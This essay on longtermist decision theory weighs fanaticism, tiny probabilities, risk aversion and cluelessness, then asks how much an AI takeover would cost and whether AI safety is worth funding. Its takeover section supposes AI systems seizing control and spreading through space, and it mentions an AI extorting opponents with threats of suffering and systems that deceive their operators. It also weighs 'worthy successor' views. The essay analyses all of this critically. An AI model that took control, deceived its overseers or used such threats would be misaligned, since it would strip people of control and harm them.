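His last argument uses Stochastic Dominance, which implies that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you must choose between a safe option and a long shot, and you are also unsure how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Your choice cannot affect those events, but their value is part of the world's total. The safe option adds a small, certain amount, so it raises the total past a given level only if the value of everything else falls just short of that level. The long shot, if it succeeds, raises the total past that level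 from much further below. If your uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the value of everything else is very unlikely to fall just short, and the long shot is better by Stochastic Dominance.

Suppose that years of archaeology would reveal exactly how much good happened there. An opponent of fanaticism would then choose the safe option, whatever the answer was. They must therefore prefer the long shot today while knowing they would reject it if they learned more.

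This works only if the uncertainty is enormous. Wilkinson uses probability distributions so wide that they have no finite average, and nobody is that unsure about the lives of a Bronze Age population. He concedes a similar point about ancient Egypt. Inhabited planets elsewhere in the universe are a better example, because their number could be anywhere from zero to astronomically large. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about them favours taking many long shots with at least a one in a billion chance of success, and probably some with much lower chances.

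### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Several thinkers have proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. This was the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, a risk that most people ignore. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768.

Nicholas Smith gives a modern argument for ignoring very small probabilities. He reasons that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any workable decision rule must allow a margin of error. Since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new threshold would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. Smith prefers a threshold that can vary from one decision to another, which is compatible with fanaticism.

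Bradley Monton argues that because people live only once, expected value is a poor guide to very unlikely bets. It works for someone who makes the same bet so often that luck averages out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with a one-in-a-trillion bet. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so even very long shots will eventually succeed. That reply is weaker for extinction than for most causes, because luck averages out over separate bets, and everyone working to prevent extinction is betting on the same outcome, humanity's survival.

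Even if it is right to ignore tiny probabilities, it is hard to say which ones. Any event becomes improbable if one describes it in enough detail, and if every detailed outcome falls below the threshold for being ignored, nothing is left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version they call tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. They still think it has an odd result near the threshold. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives is one trillionth of a percent too low, it is no better than a slightly higher chance of creating a single life.

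Kosonen (2023) concludes in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring tiny probabilities would not defeat longtermism. A forum *Summary* of the paper sets out three objections and her replies.

Estimates of extinction risk this century are above any reasonable threshold for ignoring small probabilities, which counters the objection that the risks themselves are too small to consider. A much more specific risk, such as extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055, would be below the threshold. Tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at both ends, also would not exclude extinction, because there are significant chances of both better and worse outcomes.

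Another objection is that too few future people remain to justify prioritising AI risk once one ignores space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen calculates that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, while the same amount spent on bednets saves 2.5 lives. If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, AI safety does better as long as humanity lasts another 265 years. Pandemic prevention beats bednets if humanity lasts a million years, and asteroid detection does if it lasts a billion. If fertility stays low, AI safety does only about as well as bednets, but a 10% chance that fertility recovers is too large to dismiss for someone who ignores only tiny probabilities.

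The rule also wouldn't necessarily remove the largest futures. It would exclude a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System but keep a 0.1% chance of settling other galaxies, which alone brings the average to 10^42 lives.

The objection that any one person makes too little difference is harder to answer. Kosonen compares the situation to defending the Earth from an asteroid with many interceptors, each very unlikely to work. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, at least one of a million will almost certainly succeed, yet people who ignore tiny differences would launch none. She concludes that people should plausibly consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on the forum replies that a utilitarian compares the options actually available to them, and one person cannot choose what everyone else does. The example shows that ignoring tiny differences can lead a group to disaster,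 but not why a person who cannot influence the group should reason as if they could.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives more weight to bad outcomes than expected value does. In standard expected utility theory, such a person values each additional life less than the last, and avoids fanaticism only if the total value has an upper limit. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead proposes adjusting the probabilities. Her theory starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

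Beckstead and Thomas show that discounting small probabilities in this way does not avoid fanaticism. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10^24 lives counts as a million lives instead of 10^15, but a large enough number of lives offsets the reduction.

Risk aversion may even count against survival. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that longtermists who accept a theory like Buchak's may have to recommend hastening extinction, because humanity's future could be long and miserable. Suppose that if humanity survives there is a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −100, and an 85% chance of one in which good and bad cancel out. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 10 − 5 = 5, so survival is better. With r(p) = p², it is

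**−100 + 100 × 0.95² + 100 × 0.10² = −8.75**

so extinction is better. The 10% chance of a wonderful future shrinks to a weight of 1%, while the 5% chance of a terrible one grows to almost 10%.

The result depends on the probabilities. With a 30% chance of a wonderful future and a 1% chance of a terrible one, survival is worth about +7 by the same method. Even in the original example, moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the neutral one gains about 25 times as much as lowering the chance of survival by one point. A risk-averse longtermist therefore has much more reason to prevent terrible futures, including those that a badly designed AI might create, than to hasten extinction. Killing everyone would also violate the rights of people now alive, although this objection won't persuade someone who judges actions only by their results.

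### Whether AI risk escapes the problem

People who work on AI risk often reply that Pascal's mugging does not apply because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes wrongly apply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* restricts the term further, objecting to its use for every argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes.

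The formula multiplies N by Δp, the change in the risk, not by the risk itself. So a 10% risk of catastrophe, though far larger than one chance in 10 quadrillion, gives no reason to spend anything if nobody can change it. The table compares several probabilities with the two historical thresholds, assuming that the effect of spending is proportional to the amount and that a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year for 40 years.

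| Event or effect | Probability | Above 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet)? | Above 1 in 10,000 (Buffon)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, median researcher | 10% | yes | yes |
| Catastrophe from AI, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| $1 billion of AI safety prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | yes | no |
| One researcher's career prevents it | 1 in 12.5 million | no | no |
| One vote decides a US presidential election | about 1 in 60 million | no | no |
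| A $10,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 10 billion | no | no |

A post on the EA Forum argues that the case for working on existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. On these figures, a career in AI safety is about five times as likely to make the difference as a single vote, and a $10,000 donation is less than a hundredth as likely to do so as a vote. Few people think that voters are fanatics, so a small chance of being decisive does not by itself make an action foolish. But statisticians can estimate the chance of a tied election from past results and polls, whereas the estimate of a researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe rests on Greaves and MacAskill's judgement about what $1 billion would achieve, and the true chance could be zero.

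Whether an anti-fanatical rule affects the case depends on what the rule applies to:

| Rule | What it applies to | Effect on the case for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unlikely outcomes | The chance of each outcome | Little, because both catastrophe and survival are likely enough to count |
| Tail discounting | The best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes | Can remove extremely large futures from N |
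| Ignore unlikely differences | Δp for the decision at hand | Rules out the donation and the career, and perhaps the $1 billion |
| Limit on value | The size of the payoff, at any probability | Limits how much a larger N can add |
| Buchak's risk aversion | The chance of doing at least as well as each outcome | Depends on how likely terrible futures are |

Only the rule of ignoring small chances of making a difference directly rules out a small donor acting on a 10% risk. The same rule would also rule out that donor voting, and it would rule out launching the asteroid interceptors.

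### Not knowing whether an action helps

All these rules assume that the action at least lowers the risk. In AI safety that is often unclear. Suppose researchers find a way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. The systems would be less likely to act against their users, but also more useful and easier to sell. Companies might then invest more and build dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for other safety work.

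Suppose that a $1 billion programme of this kind lowers the risk by one in 100,000 if it works as intended, and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. If the chance of backfiring is 45%, the programme lowers the risk by one in a million on balance, which saves 100 million expected lives when N is 10^14. If the chance is 55%, it loses 100 million expected lives. If N is 10^24, the gain and the loss both grow to 10^18 expected lives, so it matters more whether the programme is likely to backfire, but the size of N is no evidence either way.

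Someone with a precise estimate of the chance of backfiring will still get a definite answer, even if the estimate differs only slightly from 50%. If the chance is 49.9%, the programme saves two million lives in expectation, eight times as many as bednets. But nobody can tell 49.9% from 50.1% in such a case, and at 50.1% the programme loses two million lives in expectation.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves distinguishes it from the ordinary unpredictability of every action's effects. Helping a stranger cross the road could change whom they marry and so lead to a war centuries later, but it could just as easily prevent one, so these possibilities cancel out. Safety research that also speeds up AI development is different because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. A range of probabilities, such as 40–60%, is then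 more honest than a single figure. Mogensen examines a rule for such cases that lets people choose any option unless another is better across the whole range. If some probabilities in the range imply large expected gains and others imply large expected losses, the rule permits almost anything.

Cluelessness applies to bednets too, so it is not a reason to go back to them, at least for someone who gives the far future its full weight. Saving children's lives also affects population, economic growth and politics for generations, and nobody knows whether those effects raise or lower existential risk. With 10^24 future lives at stake, a change of only 2.5 × 10^-19 in that risk would matter as much as the 250,000 lives that $1 billion of bednets saves directly. The problem is smaller for safety work that does little to make AI systems more capable or profitable, such as testing whether a finished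 system tries to deceive its operators. But a test that misses the deception could still give a company the confidence to release the system.

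## Who would live in the future after an AI takeover

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle other planets and stars. An AI system that took control would still exist, and might mine the Solar System and send probes to other galaxies for more resources. The universe could then hold as many minds as it would under human control, or more. The loss is the difference in value between two populated futures, but Δp × N × w includes only one of them.

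Suppose that N lives of average value w follow if people keep control, and that M lives of average value v follow if AI systems take over. Lowering the chance of a takeover by Δp is then worth

**Δp × (N × w − M × v)**

If k is the value of the AI-led future divided by the value of the human-led one, this becomes

**Δp × N × w × (1 − k)**

The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's Δp of one in 100,000 for $1 billion and their restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future lives. It leaves out people alive today.

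| Value of the AI-led future (k) | Expected lives gained by $1 billion | AI safety compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion | 4,000 times as cost-effective |
| 50% | 500 million | 2,000 times |
| 99% | 10 million | 40 times |
| 100% | 0 | no gain from future lives |
| −50% | 1.5 billion | 6,000 times |

If an AI-led future would be half as good as a human-led one, that only halves the value of preventing a takeover. The case changes completely only when k, the value of an AI-led future as a percentage of the value of a human-led one, is very close to 100% or above it. At 100%, the only remaining reason to prevent a takeover is what it would do to people now alive. Above 100%, preventing it makes the long-term future worse.

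Because k compares totals, it can exceed 100% even if each AI life is worth very little. Suppose that only 10^14 people ever live, all of them on Earth, while AI systems use a hundredth of the Sun's output to run 5 × 10^30 lives. The two futures are then equally good if each AI life is worth 2 × 10^-17 of a human one. Anyone who took this comparison at face value would welcome a takeover on the slightest chance that the AI systems were happy, which is another case of fanaticism. The comparison also favours the AI future, because people who kept control could build digital minds too. It is fairer to assume that both futures have the same resources and ask who would use them better.

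### What might replace people

The systems that take over may have no experiences, in which case k is zero. Several people took this view in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion with invited philosophers and campaigners. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, compared an AI system that escapes human control to a virus, which may count as alive without mattering morally. David Manheim thought non-sentient AI was the most likely default, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience. That is weak evidence, because engineers could create sentience by accident, much as evolution produced it without design.

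AI systems might instead have welfare but pursue worthless goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warns against confusing the claim that people should care about the welfare of AI systems with the claim that they should be happy with whatever those systems choose to do. A system with rich experiences could still fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. Christiano finds it just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations as to humanity's children, the comparison optimists tend to make. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some remnant of profit. He also expects developers to be able to build systems that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, which would make it harder to tell which ones do.

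*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people place a low value on futures after an AI takeover because they picture a "paperclip maximiser", a system that turns everything into paperclips. The post relies partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of why people hold a view. The objection still has some force, because systems trained on human writing could end up with goals much closer to ours than a paperclip maximiser's. But these goals may not include creating good lives.

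Christiano thinks some unaligned systems would be worthy heirs. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must produce at least 90% of the value of an aligned AI. He was very uncertain, but guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by building it. He added that further thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%. With k at 25%, AI safety is still 3,000 times as cost-effective as bednets on the restricted estimate.

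His argument starts from the golden rule. If people would want powerful aliens to treat humanity well, they have some reason to treat alien minds well too, including those they build. In his deliberately strange example, a civilisation that fears it cannot align its AI simulates evolution until intelligent beings appear, then shows them the real world and gives them control. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet but gain another by emerging from somebody else's simulation, and none would need to accept a 10% chance of extinction. Selfish civilisations could gain by keeping their own planet and taking another, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated beings would hand over control to others in the same way.

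Christiano doesn't think anyone could practically build AI this way. One difficulty is that the simulators must predict how the beings would act once they had enough computing power to run their own simulations, and that prediction could be as hard as alignment. The beings in the example also evolved much as people did, so the example is poor evidence about systems that companies train to do office work. Christiano would prefer aligned AI even to a successor that is likely to be good, because people who keep control can think for longer and still hand over power later.

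Some of the disagreement about k is about values rather than machines. In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, the researcher Fin Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view with a "worthy successor" view, which he associates with Dan Faggella. In the first view, a future without recognisably human values seems empty even if nothing morally offensive happens in it. In the second, a great future must differ radically from the present, perhaps including who lives in it. Both sides want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should follow.

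### How digital minds could outweigh people

A human-led future might also consist mostly of digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. It gives nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, some of which depend on what wellbeing is.

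Copying software takes moments, so a population of digital minds could grow in a few years as much as a human population does in centuries. Each mind could also need few resources to live. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, and so have thousands of years of experience in a single year. That takes more hardware, but it means a mind that already exists could benefit greatly from extra resources. Even someone who sees no value in creating new minds might therefore have to give such a mind a large share of them.

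Digital minds might also feel things more intensely than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, as in a fire, but can't gain as much from any single meal. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pain. They could also remove boredom, or create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

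*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates two ways of outweighing people. The original paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals, but a trillion ordinary digital minds could outweigh people without any one of them being a super-beneficiary. The distinction makes no difference to N × w, which only adds up welfare, but it matters to people who think that many small claims can never outweigh one person's very large claim.

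Digital minds would strain ordinary institutions as well as utilitarian ones. If they multiplied quickly and had an equal right to a basic income, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. With equal votes, they would control taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying could be fair, since societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could have a baby every few minutes.

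They then compare giving all resources to people, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving people 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as leaving people nothing. It might also be more than 90% as good for people as having everything, because total resources would be so large. If 8.2 billion people shared 0.01% of the Sun's output, each would get about five trillion watts, roughly a quarter of what all of humanity uses today.

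Under this compromise, people get a ten-thousandth of the resources and turn them into wellbeing less efficiently, so they account for less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a human-led future. So k depends almost entirely on what kinds of minds receive the other 99.99% of the resources in each future, and how well their lives go.

### When a larger population is worse

A larger population improves the future only if the lives in it are good on average. Suppose 99% of minds have lives worth 1, while the other 1% suffer so intensely that each life is worth −200. The average is 0.99 − 2, or about −1. A population of a hundred trillion with this mix would be about as bad as a hundred trillion lives worth 1 would be good, and settling the galaxy would multiply the harm.

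An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is the possibility of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor have argued that reducing these risks is a neglected priority, and Brian Tomasik has argued that settling space would probably create more suffering than it prevents. Their case does not depend on anyone wanting others to suffer. Pain seems to be widespread among vertebrates, which suggests that it is a simple and effective way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence might therefore build something similar into worker robots or smaller AI systems. People evolved empathy because they lived together and depended on one another, but a superintelligence with no rivals might have no use for it.

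Tomasik has also pointed to near misses in alignment. An AI with no interest in people would probably have little reason to keep them alive, but one that protects human life and ignores human happiness might keep them alive in terrible conditions for a very long time. Conflict is another danger, because an AI could try to extract concessions from an opponent that cares about suffering by threatening to create it.

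Those who expect a good future reply that many people want happiness for its own sake, while very few want suffering for its own sake. If powerful agents deliberately shape the future, they would therefore probably create far more happiness than suffering. Shulman and Bostrom add that humanity can thrive without creating extremely bad lives, and that nearly every moral view wants to avoid them, so a ban could be part of almost any compromise. Factory farming is a serious problem for this argument, because most people who buy cheap meat do not want animals to suffer, yet enormous numbers of animals do. Owners of digital workers could be equally indifferent, and Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) warns that people might deny AI systems welfare rights out of self-interest.

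Pessimism about human control affects the case for preventing asteroid strikes differently from the case for preventing an AI takeover. Suppose a human-led future is worth −10, an AI-led one −30, and an empty universe zero. Preventing an asteroid from wiping out humanity then makes things worse by 10, but preventing an AI takeover makes them better by 20. Someone who expects humanity to cause more suffering than happiness could still have a strong reason to work on AI safety. That reason would disappear if the AI-led future were worth zero.

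### Raising the value of survival

Forethought, a research group that includes MacAskill, published a series of essays called *Better Futures* in August 2025. The essays are mostly about futures that are good but far less good than they could be. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of them, said that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were unimportant or very unlikely.

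The series divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

**value of the future ≈ S × F**

S is the probability that humanity survives this century, meaning that nothing happens to make the future nearly worthless. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over how good the future might be. "Nearly worthless" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the same scale.

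In the main example, S is 80% and F is 10%. MacAskill (2025) describes these values as close to his own views in *Introducing Better Futures*. They make the future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

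| Survival (S) | Quality if humanity survives (F) | One point of F compared with one point of S | Solving F completely compared with solving S completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times as valuable | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse set F so low because they think the best futures are a narrow target and people are unlikely to converge on it. A rich and peaceful society might seem like a utopia to its members and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. Moorhouse acknowledges that comparing everything with the best feasible future can make such a society sound barren, although its joys and discoveries would be just as real.

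Forethought also argues that worlds that need saving are probably bad in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and F at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected value of F in the saved world is then only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if F were 10%.

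The series' low F also raises k, because k compares an AI-led future with the future people would actually create. If a human-led future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, an AI-led future worth 5% of the best is half as good as the human-led one. People who are pessimistic about human choices should therefore worry somewhat less about losing control, unless they are at least as pessimistic about what AI systems would choose.

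### Whether anyone can improve F

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection. Forethought guesses that, compared with improving survival, improving F is about 100 times larger in scale, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two roughly cancel out, so taken literally, these guesses make work on F about 100 times as valuable. But Forethought concludes only that improving F and improving survival are of comparable priority. That caution seems sensible, since tractability is the least certain of the three numbers.

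The argument about neglect relies on how much people would pay to avoid dying. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill expects some of this money to be spent as the dangers become obvious, whereas hardly anyone will pay to improve the use of distant galaxies. Participants in Tremlett's symposium doubted that a number designed for ordinary safety regulations can support such a calculation. Even if it can, the lack of interest in distant galaxies may show that improving their use is hard as well as neglected.

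Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo changes to values and institutions. Work on F may therefore depend on some event that fixes values or institutions for good. MacAskill replied that such a "lock-in" is considerably more likely this century than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution or keep a ruler in power indefinitely, and whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it against any attacker. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

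The philosopher Tyler John described attempts to change the long-term future as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. MacAskill's stated aim is "viatopia", which is more modest than a fixed utopia. He uses the term for a society with very low existential risk where many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* similarly suggested that people should improve their ship rather than steer for one small island they will probably miss.

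F may also be much higher than the series assumes. MacAskill imagines a very large and happy population that knows everything science can discover, has ended war and restored nature, but stays in the Solar System until the Sun dies. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future has less than one part in 10^22 of the value that was possible, because there are about 10^22 reachable stars. He finds that hard to believe. If value instead has an upper limit that such a society nearly reaches, F could be around 90%. With S at 80%, guaranteeing survival would then add more than twice as much value as raising F to 100%.

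In March 2025, the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked whether the next unit of effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which "we" survive. The introductory post, *Announcing*, defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good lives.

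People's estimates depended heavily on how they defined extinction. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century well below 1% because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI systems behind. Colbourn, who thinks those systems would not matter morally, put it at about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of reaching a point this century after which intelligent life on Earth would never recover. One voter in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* said that reducing AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies.

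Preventing an AI takeover can thus count as work on survival or on quality, depending on the definition, but the definition doesn't change its value. Forethought counts a worthless takeover as a failure to survive, and says it does not want to win the argument by moving AI safety into the other category. For a donor choosing between causes, the series therefore challenges the case for preventing pandemics more than the case for aligning AI with good values, which may improve both S and F.

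### If other civilisations would fill the space

Aliens might use whatever humanity leaves unused. Suppose they would eventually use a share A of the resources within humanity's reach if nobody from Earth did, that they would use them as well as people would, and that any civilisation from Earth would split that share evenly with them. Let the value of all the resources, used as people would use them, be 1.

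If humanity survives, people use 1 − A/2 and the aliens use A/2, for a total of 1. If an asteroid kills everyone, the aliens use A, so the loss is **1 − A**. If worthless AI systems take over, they occupy humanity's share and leave the aliens A/2, so the loss is **1 − A/2**. If the AI-led share is worth a fraction k of what people would have made of it, the loss is **(1 − k) × (1 − A/2)**.

| Share aliens would use (A) | Loss from an asteroid | Loss from a takeover by worthless AI | Loss from a takeover with k at 50% |
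|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Forethought considers it about as likely as not that aliens would settle this part of the universe if humanity did not, which roughly matches the middle row. (Its formula subtracts only A/2 for human extinction, apparently because it leaves out the resources that humanity would have to share.) In that row, a takeover by worthless AI is 1.5 times as bad as an asteroid. A takeover would be the smaller loss only if the AI-led share were worth more than a third of the human-led one. A commenter on *Announcing* ranked the outcomes in the same order, expecting aliens to share human preferences substantially more than misaligned AI systems would.

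Other species on Earth could also replace humanity after a pandemic that killed only people. Forethought thinks one of them would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Mogensen doubts this, because the kind of culture that accumulates knowledge over generations may not evolve readily. If the chance were 50% and the new civilisation were as good as ours, the pandemic loss in the middle row would fall to 0.25, a third of the loss from a worthless AI takeover. An AI system that controlled the Earth would probably prevent any such recovery.

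In a 2021 paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Robin Hanson and three colleagues estimated how common expanding alien civilisations are. They argue that if intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later in the universe's history than humanity did. They explain why humanity appeared so early by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the available space and prevent new ones from arising.

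Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of unlikely steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations appear. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations, which suggests that these civilisations expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does. The model implies that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet another civilisation of this kind 200 million to two billion years from now.

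Thirty million galaxies are only about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as affectable, so the model cuts the largest estimates of N by a factor of at least several hundred. Alien neighbours would also fill most of the space if humanity died out. If those neighbours live well, an asteroid that killed all humans would do little harm to the distant future, whereas an AI that created nothing of value could keep thousands of galaxies from them. But the model assumes that humanity is a typical draw from a larger group, much as the Doomsday argument does, and it gives no information about what aliens value. Aliens may also have lost control to their own AI systems.

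## Whether the case for reducing AI risk needs future people

Most of the disputes so far, from birth rates to alien civilisations, concern people who do not yet exist. These disputes would matter much less if AI safety were worth funding for the sake of people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety costs about $12,000 per expected life saved when only present people count, three times as much as bednets. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, anywhere in the world, would therefore do better to fund bednets. But governments of rich countries often pay millions of dollars to save one of their own citizens, and AI safety could be cheap by that standard.

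### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. The test puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists ask people what they would pay for such a reduction, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, within a range of $7 million to $16.5 million. A programme passes the test if

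**cut in each citizen's risk of death × number of citizens × value of a statistical life > cost**

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which combine to a risk of at least 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this risk is 1.85% per decade. Each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

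They propose a ten-year programme for the United States and expect it to cost less than $400 billion. The items they list add up to about $320 billion.

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176 billion |
| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
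| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

Shulman and Thornley judge that the programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this goes to Americans already alive, and their share alone exceeds the cost. With inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

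AI accounts for only about 3% of the listed spending, so the whole programme could pass the test even if the AI part were useless. But the same test can be applied to the AI part alone. On the less favourable inputs, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the first $1 billion implies a reduction of 1 in 10,000 for $10 billion, if each later billion reduces the risk as much as the first. That is more than six times what the test requires, and the test counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the people protected.

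The weak point is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have a better argument for pandemics, which have a historical record that AI takeovers lack. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

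### Where longtermists would want more

Under the American test, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would justify spending between $646 billion and about $1.6 trillion, depending on the inputs. A longtermist who expects a hundred trillion future lives would count the same cut as saving 100 billion lives in expectation. At $4,000 per life, the price of saving one with bednets, the cut would be worth $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output.

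Shulman and Thornley think that a democracy could not spend as much on preventing catastrophes as longtermism recommends, because most voters would withdraw their support. The government would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts. It might also pay researchers large salaries to leave dangerous fields, or build colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from everyone else so that they can restart civilisation after a catastrophe.

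They also argue that the extra spending would achieve little, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

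The clearest disagreement is over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as well-stocked refuges where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save almost no one now alive, so they do badly on the ordinary test. But American agencies sometimes count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The Justice Department, for example, has considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

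Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should not press governments, even in private lobbying, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay, though they may try to persuade citizens to care more about the distant future. This is a reasonable rule for governments, which spend other people's money, but it gives private donors no reason to limit their own spending in the same way.

### Jones on how much to spend

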